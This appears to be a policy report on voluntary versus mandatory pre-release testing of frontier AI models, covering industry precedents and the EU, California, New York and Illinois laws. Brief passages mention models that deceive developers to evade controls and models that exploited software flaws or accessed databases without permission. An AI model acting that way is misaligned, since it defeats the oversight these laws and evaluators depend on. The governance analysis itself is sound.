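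Some limits would remain even if developers were more generous. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI.

Outsiders also see little of what companies do before a release. OpenAI said that its own staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely before evaluators finished testing it. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their evaluators, though both say that payment never depends on the findings. OpenAI says that CAISI, UK AISI and METR have no financial ties to it beyond free use of its models for testing. METR has published findings from pre-release tests after OpenAI reviewed and redacted them, and said that the redactions did not change its conclusions.

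### Vague promises and signs of improvement

Companies can fairly object that some of the commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether they were kept. The White House text includes a commitment to "advance privacy" but doesn't define what would count. But vague wording can raise a company's score as well as lower it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

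The objection is also weaker for the safety frameworks because the companies wrote those themselves, so a company that replaces "would" with "may" has chosen to be vague. Other promises were clear from the start, yet six Seoul signatories did not publish a framework, and xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

Compliance has improved in some respects. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators have recently had more time and could more often read a model's reasoning. Meta now describes its threat models in more detail and has widened its testing, which helped it rise from sixth place to fourth in the index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found more safety benchmarks and more government testing institutes, but judged progress uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

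The grades do not show a general improvement, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did. Among the eight companies in both that edition and the summer 2026 edition, Meta's grade rose, while those of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell. OpenAI's may also have fallen, since the 2026 edition gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another. The institute added two indicators between the editions and the panel changed slightly, so small changes in grade mean little.

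It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is voluntary. The institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If companies wrote more because a law was about to require it, their new frameworks are poor evidence that they keep promises when no law requires them to. Outside testing is better evidence for the voluntary approach. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government test their models in August 2024, before California's or the European Union's rules took effect, and UK AISI still relies on developers' consent to test their models.

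## Do voluntary schemes lead to mandatory rules?

Broken voluntary promises would matter less if voluntary schemes usually became law. California turned companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. Britain promised binding rules in 2024 but still tests models only with their developers' consent. The record in AI is short, but economists have studied the same question in industries such as chemicals, where voluntary schemes are much older.

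### How companies can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by voluntarily giving campaigners part of what they want. Campaigning takes time and money, so the companies clean up just enough that the remaining gains from a law would not justify the effort of campaigning for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a testing law would be worth 100 points to the public, and a campaign for it would take effort equivalent to 30 points and have a 50 per cent chance of success. If companies do nothing, campaigners can expect a net gain of 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, so they go ahead. If companies voluntarily provide testing worth 40, a law would add only 60. The expected net gain would then be 0.5 × 60 − 30 = 0, so campaigners have no reason to start.

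Suppose also that the companies lose half a point for each point of testing. They would lose 20 points by agreeing to voluntary testing worth 40. If they fought the campaign, they would lose 25 on average, because there is a 50 per cent chance of a law that would lose them 50, so they prefer to test. The public also does better, with 40 points instead of an expected 20, though a law that was certain to pass would have given it 100.

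| Cost of campaign | Chance of success | Testing needed to stop the campaign | Cost of that testing | Expected cost of fighting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 25 | Voluntary testing, no campaign |
| 30 | 75% | 60 | 30 | 37.5 | More voluntary testing, no campaign |
| 10 | 50% | 80 | 40 | 25 | No voluntary testing, and a campaign |
| 30 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No voluntary testing, no campaign |

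The companies do the most voluntarily when a law is likely but campaigning for it is expensive. If campaigning becomes cheap, for example because a disaster has made the public angry, doing enough to satisfy the campaigners costs the companies more than fighting them. If a law is very unlikely, the companies can ignore the campaigners.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to release less. The result supports the claim that companies respond to the threat of a law, although conservation groups can also pressure companies in other ways, such as boycotts. The study does not show that the reductions prevented any law.

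The theory fits AI less well than it fits pollution. A factory's chimney filter stays in place after a campaign ends, but a developer can quickly rewrite its safety framework. Campaigners can also check published emissions figures more easily than they can check a secret test. And many groups already campaign for AI laws and do not have to organise again, so voluntary measures are less likely to persuade them to stop.

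### Voluntary schemes with and without a threat behind them

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that agencies in Japan and Europe can encourage companies to join a voluntary programme by threatening stricter rules. Mexico's Clean Industry Program offered a reward that depended on existing law, since a certified company could in effect delay inspections and possible fines.

Voluntary schemes also exist where there is little threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), by the economist Thomas Lyon, who helped build the model above, offers a different explanation for them. In some schemes, the government gives companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers treated these schemes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may be weak tools that governments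 use when political opposition has made a tax impossible.

On that account, the voluntary scheme exists because there is no law, rather than the scheme preventing a law. This fits American federal policy in 2026 quite well. Opponents persuaded President Trump to cancel even a voluntary 90-day review in May, so a mandatory one would have had little chance that month. The president was unlikely to support a law, so it would be a mistake to blame the weaker June order for preventing one.

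### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary scheme is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. It followed a 1984 leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's trade association started the programme in October 1989 and required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt it.

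*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with ten principles and more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in their offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

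King and Lenox compared each plant's toxic emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size and industry. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and combined the plants' results into a score for each company. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their sectors, and from 1990 to 1996 members improved more slowly than non-members.

The second result is less certain than it looks. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

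Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period of the study, without any visible help from the scheme. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

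AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that developers choose their own thresholds and usually judge for themselves whether they have met them. The comparison is imperfect because a handful of frontier developers are easier to watch than 180 chemical companies. But King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. The AI commitments that sixteen companies signed could have that effect, at least until someone checks which companies kept them.

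The American nuclear industry ran a scheme with stronger enforcement. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected plants and twice chose to give its findings to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute could therefore rely on a regulator to punish a company that ignored it. CAISI's testers have no such regulator, though the Commerce Department came close to acting as one when it used export controls against Anthropic.

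Responsible Care did become stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quotes the industry citing these changes in its reply to Lenox. Companies can therefore strengthen a voluntary scheme under criticism without a new law, although here it took more than a decade. King and Lenox studied pollution, not legislation, so their work cannot show whether Responsible Care prevented stricter environmental laws.

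### The European code on disinformation

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a European Union code of practice against online disinformation. The European Commission had warned them that it might propose binding rules if the results were poor. In 2020 the Commission found that the platforms applied the code inconsistently and that there was no agreed way to measure success. The companies signed a stronger version in June 2022. By then European legislators had agreed on the Digital Services Act, a binding law on how large platforms manage risks.

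The Commission connected the code to that law in July 2025. Platforms may still decline to sign, but a very large platform that signs must now pay for a yearly independent audit of its commitments. Regulators can treat compliance as evidence that the platform is reducing risks as the law requires.

Some companies promised less as the law approached. Twitter left the code in May 2023, about three months before the act's duties began to apply to it. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the conversion. AI developers have a similar reason to promise less in their frameworks wherever a law requires them to keep those promises.

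The disinformation code became partly binding under a threat that the Commission had made openly and could carry out. But the Digital Services Act also covers illegal goods, advertising and much else, and legislators would very probably have passed it even if the code had never existed.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

American AI policy moved from voluntary commitments to mandatory rules within about three months. In July 2023 the first companies made commitments to the White House that they intended to keep until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30.

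The order used the Defense Production Act to turn part of those commitments into a duty to report. It applied mainly to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights and how the models had performed in red-team tests. The order did not require outside testing or let the government block a release.

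In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

The voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sides still found useful, survived the change of administration. The reporting duty was easier to lose because it was based on an executive order, which President Trump revoked. If Congress had written the duty into a statute, he could not have removed it on his own.

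The commitments were probably not the reason for the executive order, though it followed them quickly. When the White House announced the commitments in July, it said it was already drafting an executive order. The commitments may have influenced the order's contents, since both dealt with red-team tests and the security of model weights.

### Safety frameworks as a legal duty

California offers better evidence that voluntary practice can lead to law. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and two years later SB 53 made such frameworks mandatory for large developers. New York and Illinois also passed frontier safety laws, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar document from developers.

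SB 1047, California's earlier, stricter bill, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law enacted a year later required a document that most leading developers already wrote, so legislators could answer the objection that it was impractical by pointing to the documents on the companies' own websites.

A voluntary scheme can make a law more likely but also less demanding, because a law that adopts an industry practice tends to adopt its weaknesses too. SB 53, for example, lets developers decide much of what goes into their frameworks.

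The earlier four-cell model gave the law a fixed value, so it left out the possibility that a voluntary scheme weakens the law. Suppose, as before, that an advocate values a strong law at 10 and the scheme's immediate benefit at 1. The scheme raises the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.6, but weakens the law so much that the advocate values it at only 4. The advocate's expected value is then 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 with the scheme and 0.4 × 10 = 4 without it, so the advocate should oppose the scheme even though it makes a law more likely.

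The frameworks came before these laws but may not have caused them. Public alarm about AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it could have led both companies to make promises and legislators to propose bills. SB 1047 supports this explanation. A state senator introduced it in February 2024, when few companies had published a framework, so some Californian legislators wanted a law before the voluntary practice was well established.

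Voluntary schemes may also come first because companies expect mandatory rules. A company that expects a law has good reason to adopt a mild version early, to prepare for the law and to influence its drafting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic's framework.

People also remember the voluntary schemes that became law better than the ones that faded away. A fair test would compare similar places with and without a voluntary scheme, but there are very few such pairs in AI policy. The wording of the laws is more informative. SB 53 requires the same kind of document that companies had invented. This is strong evidence that voluntary practice shaped the law's form, but much weaker evidence that it caused the law to pass.

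### Britain's postponed legislation

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* reports that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February that Labour would legally require AI companies to share their test results. The new government's first King's Speech, in July 2024, mentioned requirements for these developers but did not explain them.

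The government never introduced the bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* calls it "conspicuously absent" from a later speech, despite Labour's repeated commitments. In May 2026 the government announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One of the bills would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could try out new AI products.

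Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on December 6, 2026, saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might pass such a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Reynolds also rejects the idea that you can simply "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

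Voluntary testing is holding back a law in the UK because UK AISI's access to models depends on the goodwill of the companies that a law would regulate, so the government has something to lose. Maxwell and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which voluntary action placates campaigners, but campaigners in the UK have not been placated. Only days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal.

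The fear is reasonable for a country of Britain's size. Parliament can set conditions for AI products sold in Britain, as the Labour MP Liam Byrne points out. Making an American company hand over a model before releasing it in America would be much harder. A developer could launch elsewhere first, and UK AISI would then see the model later than it does now. Congress would have much less reason to worry, since most leading Western developers are American.

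But voluntary access isn't secure either. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy. It warns that cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about safety.

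The government's account supports the committee. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for UK AISI, which strongly suggests that the access was not secure. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

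Britain may still acquire testing powers through a cybersecurity law. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and says detailed rules and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

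If Smith is right, ministers are seeking a power to test models while rejecting a duty to test every one. The two positions are compatible, because an inspector could use the power after an incident without delaying any release. As of early December, though, UK AISI still needed developers' consent to test models before release.

### How procurement can make a voluntary framework compulsory

A government can also make testing a condition of doing business with it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that this is the most likely future for the June 2026 order. She relies mainly on two precedents.

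The first is the FedRAMP programme for cloud services.

1. In 2011 the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. A supplier had no general legal duty to take part.
2. Agencies lacked the expertise or the time to assess each service from the beginning, so they came to rely on the common approval. A supplier without one struggled to win federal business.
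3. In 2022 Congress put the programme into law.

The second is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which the Pentagon requires from many of its contractors.

1. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to handle sensitive but unclassified information in a consistent way.
2. The Defense Department extended security requirements for such information to its contractors, who at first mostly vouched for their own compliance.
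3. The department then designed the certification, which requires an outside assessment for some of the more sensitive work. Contractors lobbied against it, narrowed it and delayed it for years.
4. Since November 2025 the department has been adding the requirement to its contracts. A company without the right level cannot win a contract that specifies it.

Both programmes took more than a decade to reach their final step. Neither made it illegal to sell an uncertified product to private customers.

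An agency buying an AI service could follow the same path, first giving extra marks to bidders that use a tested model and later making this a pass-or-fail condition. Once every serious bidder had taken part, the agency would have little to lose by making the change. A developer that had joined voluntarily in the first year would then have to stay in the scheme to keep its customer.

The condition would also reach companies that never sell directly to the government. Suppose a consulting firm uses a developer's model to process claims for a federal agency. If the contract requires a tested model, the firm must get the developer to submit its model for testing or find another supplier. The firm also certifies that it meets the contract's terms, and a false certification can expose it to penalties under the False Claims Act, so it has a strong reason to pass the requirement on to the developer.

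Federal agencies have already used this route for AI, though for a different purpose. President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" led to guidance from the White House budget office, which the Energy Department wrote into its contracts about a year after the order. The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, and a contractor that breaks it may lose the contract. Officials can therefore use purchasing power to influence what models say as well as how safe they are.

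FedRAMP and CMMC are cases in which a voluntary framework became a requirement, but other frameworks have stayed voluntary for most companies. The standards agency NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. A 2017 order made federal agencies use it, but most private companies are still free to ignore it. Tillipman also wrote in June, before officials had finished the testing framework, so the argument is a forecast. A March 2026 memorandum is some evidence for that forecast, since it has CAISI support the evaluation of AI models on a platform that federal agencies use to try them out.

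Even a strict purchasing rule would be a poor substitute for a testing law. It could keep an untested model out of federal offices but not off the public internet, where an attacker would use it. It would also work best on developers that want federal contracts, and those are probably not the ones that worry safety advocates most. Tillipman's own main concern is that the June framework would become a requirement based on a classified standard that bidders and courts could not examine, whereas FedRAMP's standard was public.

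### Conditions that favour a law or a voluntary scheme

A serious incident can lead to both voluntary schemes and mandatory rules. The Bhopal disaster helped persuade Congress to make factories publish their toxic releases. It also led to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which began three years later. King and Lenox used the published data to show how little the programme had achieved. The Hugging Face hack in 2026 led to both a voluntary alliance and calls for a law. Companies can usually act faster than legislators, so an incident is more likely to produce a law if a bill is already written.

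A credible threat of legislation improves voluntary schemes more reliably than it produces laws. Companies have a reason to behave well as long as the threat lasts, and legislators may then see less need to act. The European Commission avoided part of this problem by reviewing the disinformation code after a fixed period and saying in advance what might follow. An American legislature could do something similar by passing a law that takes effect only if developers have not met published testing standards by a certain date. Someone would have to measure compliance, which the White House never arranged for the 2023 commitments.

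Testing capacity seems to influence what a law contains more than whether it passes. Britain has one of the world's strongest testing institutes but no frontier AI law. California passed a law without a comparable institute, and that law mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. OpenAI's blueprint would also delay the compulsory test until CAISI was ready. Better-funded voluntary testing could therefore lead to a compulsory test sooner, but only if legislators already want one.

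Division within the industry probably makes a law more likely. The model of Maxwell and colleagues works best when companies act together, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains why they often don't. The whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. A developer that already pays for careful testing may then want a law that makes its competitors pay for it too.

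Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding rules, which makes it harder for opponents to present a law as an attack on the industry. But their support doesn't guarantee that a law will pass. The May 2026 draft order failed despite their support, even though it would have burdened their competitors far less than a law would.

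## What binding rules require and whether they improve testing

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires an outsider to test a model before release. The EU AI Act comes closest, because under it developers must test their own models and officials may run further tests. The three state laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise what they find.

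### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. A protocol usually becomes standard only after testers have used it for some time. By then it may be too easy for the newest models, so providers could struggle to use tests that are both standardised and up to date.

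The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and the code came out in July 2025. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts call their work a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still test its models and show in some other way that the testing is good enough.

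The code is stricter than the Act about outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its reasoning, and its activations and gradients, which are internal values that can help explain why a model gave a particular answer. None of the outside testing that four leading developers described to the institute in 2026 involved access that deep. On paper, the code, which was written to explain a legal duty, therefore requires more than developers were offering voluntarily.

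A signatory may do without outside evaluators if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if the signatory cannot find any after reasonable efforts. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the code. If every qualified group were as short of capacity as METR was when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a signatory could release a model without any outside test and still follow the code.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2, 2026. Officials can demand documents and information, and may begin with a "structured dialogue", according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Under *Article 92*, they can also evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, using a software interface or the model's source code. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* quotes the rule that each request for access must give reasons and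 a deadline, and that failing to provide it can bring a fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but developers do not need its approval before a release. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

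### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 applies most of its duties to a "large frontier developer", one that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and of how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by stating that it used none.

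The law also covers models that a developer uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The public has no right to see these summaries.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to explain why it dropped its cyber thresholds after releasing Grok 4. But a developer could still raise a threshold, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later.

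New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* describes a 2025 bill with outside audits, penalties of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version has no audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lacks the ban, and it caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

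The remaining law is close to California's but requires faster reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may consider more reporting and publication requirements, but the text does not mention requiring outside tests. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

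### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit to the same basic design. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees this as a move from transparency to verification. The audits begin in January 2028, and the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets several conditions for them:

- The auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
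- The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
- The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking.
- The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law's requirements.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

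Suppose a developer's framework commits it to run 200 cyber tests on each model and to hold back any model that passes more than 50. An auditor could find that staff ran only 80 tests, or that the company released a model that had passed 60. But the auditor would not have to repeat the tests or judge whether 50 was a sensible limit. The auditor's legal right of access covers "materials" but does not explicitly include the model.

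A yearly audit can also lag behind a developer's releases. A developer in Illinois could release a model in February and replace it before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

Both Illinois and New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The statement mostly lists addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous. The requirement therefore only partly resembles registration in China, which Loesel warned had turned into licensing.

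### The four laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year; lighter duties for smaller ones | Same as California | Same as California |
| Testing | Required, including adversarial testing | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides |
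| Outside evaluation | Not required by the Act; the voluntary code requires it, with two exceptions | None required; the developer reports how far outsiders took part | None required; the developer reports how far outsiders took part | Yearly compliance audit from 2028; no outside test of the model |
| Publication | No general duty to publish test results; the Commission can demand documents | Safety framework, and summaries of assessments and results for each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
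| Power to block | No approval before release; the Commission can order a recall | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The biggest companies could face much larger penalties in Europe than in California. A developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. It might accept the California fine to release a profitable model a month early, though bad publicity or a private lawsuit could cost it more than the fine.

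Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard because developers operate nationwide. The laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording, which supports the second view. But the shared standard covers only disclosure, and just one state also requires an audit.

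### Dangers that the state laws may miss

All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight".

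An attack in which a hacker directs a model step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos because of what attackers might do with it. The leading developers test for this danger, though the state laws may not require them to.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Assuming the Hugging Face hack injured nobody, OpenAI would probably have had to report a similar incident only if the model had deceived the company in this way.

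The computing threshold leaves another gap. If a developer learned to train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the state laws would impose no duties on it for that model, however dangerous the model was. The European threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

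### Pending bills

California is already considering tougher rules. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), its legislature has created a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. An audited developer that is later sued over harm from its AI can cite the audit as relevant evidence. A separate law will require AI auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by mid-November, whether independent verification should become mandatory and whether auditors should work inside AI companies.

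Legislators introduced several bills on December 7. One proposal would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as reported in PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes two of the bills:

- AB 1, the ASSURE Act, comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, with Speaker Rivas as a co-author. Mowshowitz thinks it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".
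- SB 27, from Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in that research. It could also let the government limit how fast capabilities advance.

Both bills are at the start of the legislative process. Moses notes that California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to an earlier date. The bills also face a federal obstacle, a Justice Department task force that is targeting California's AI laws.

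The bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which would greatly increase CAISI's budget, is still a draft, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for compulsory evaluation are still proposals. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

A developer may comply with Illinois's law by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, although Congress could still override the state law directly.

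### Early evidence on results

There is little direct evidence yet on whether these laws have improved testing. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, New York's law has not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. California has the longest record among the states.

In a Carnegie Endowment study published a year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and others call the law "a critical first step". They say its value is that it produces evidence for later policies. Over that year, some hypothetical dangers became real, as models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The researchers conclude that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their recommendations suggest that requiring disclosure has not by itself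 produced enough outside testing.

The study is mainly a guide to implementing the law, and it treats some basic choices as still open, such as how detailed a safety framework should be. If California accepts a vague framework, the duty to comply with it will not mean much. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law's text with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It did not assess how developers have behaved under the law.

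The best sign that binding rules affect developers is the Future of Life Institute's finding that safety frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines approached. But a more complete framework does not necessarily lead to better testing. A comparison group is also hard to find because nearly all leading American developers operate in California and are subject to the same law.

A common worry is that binding rules will lead companies to withhold their models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by Lidiard and colleagues, reports that companies have sometimes released models late in the European Union and Britain, or not at all. Britain has no frontier AI law, so a legal duty to test cannot explain all of these delays.

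### Whether evaluation is ready to carry legal force

One argument against stronger testing requirements is that evaluation is still too immature to support them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie study describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting.

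Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, and place the best current practice at the first. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second, which involves more confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so nobody could currently comply with a law that required that much certainty.

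#### Staff and deadlines

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how many testers a compulsory regime might need. Suppose five developers each release six new models or major updates a year, and each release needs 20 working days of testing by 20 specialists, five for each of four dangers. That comes to 30 releases × 20 days × 20 specialists = 12,000 days a year, or about 55 people working 220 days each. If each person cost $400,000, about the entry-level pay at Anthropic, the staff would cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget, before any spending on computers.

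The average also understates the difficulty, because releases often come close together. If four developers finished their models in the same month, the agency would need 80 specialists at once. With fewer, it would have to delay a release, shorten the tests or let a model through without them.

Experts are scarce, and they move between organizations. By the time Carnegie published its study, one author had joined the California office that receives developers' reports and another had joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had served on its advisory group while at the Foundation for American Innovation, had moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge but make independence harder to guarantee. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Illinois's rules on financial interests do not include one.

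Legislators may also need time to learn. They are still finding out what evaluators do and what can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

#### Thresholds and effort

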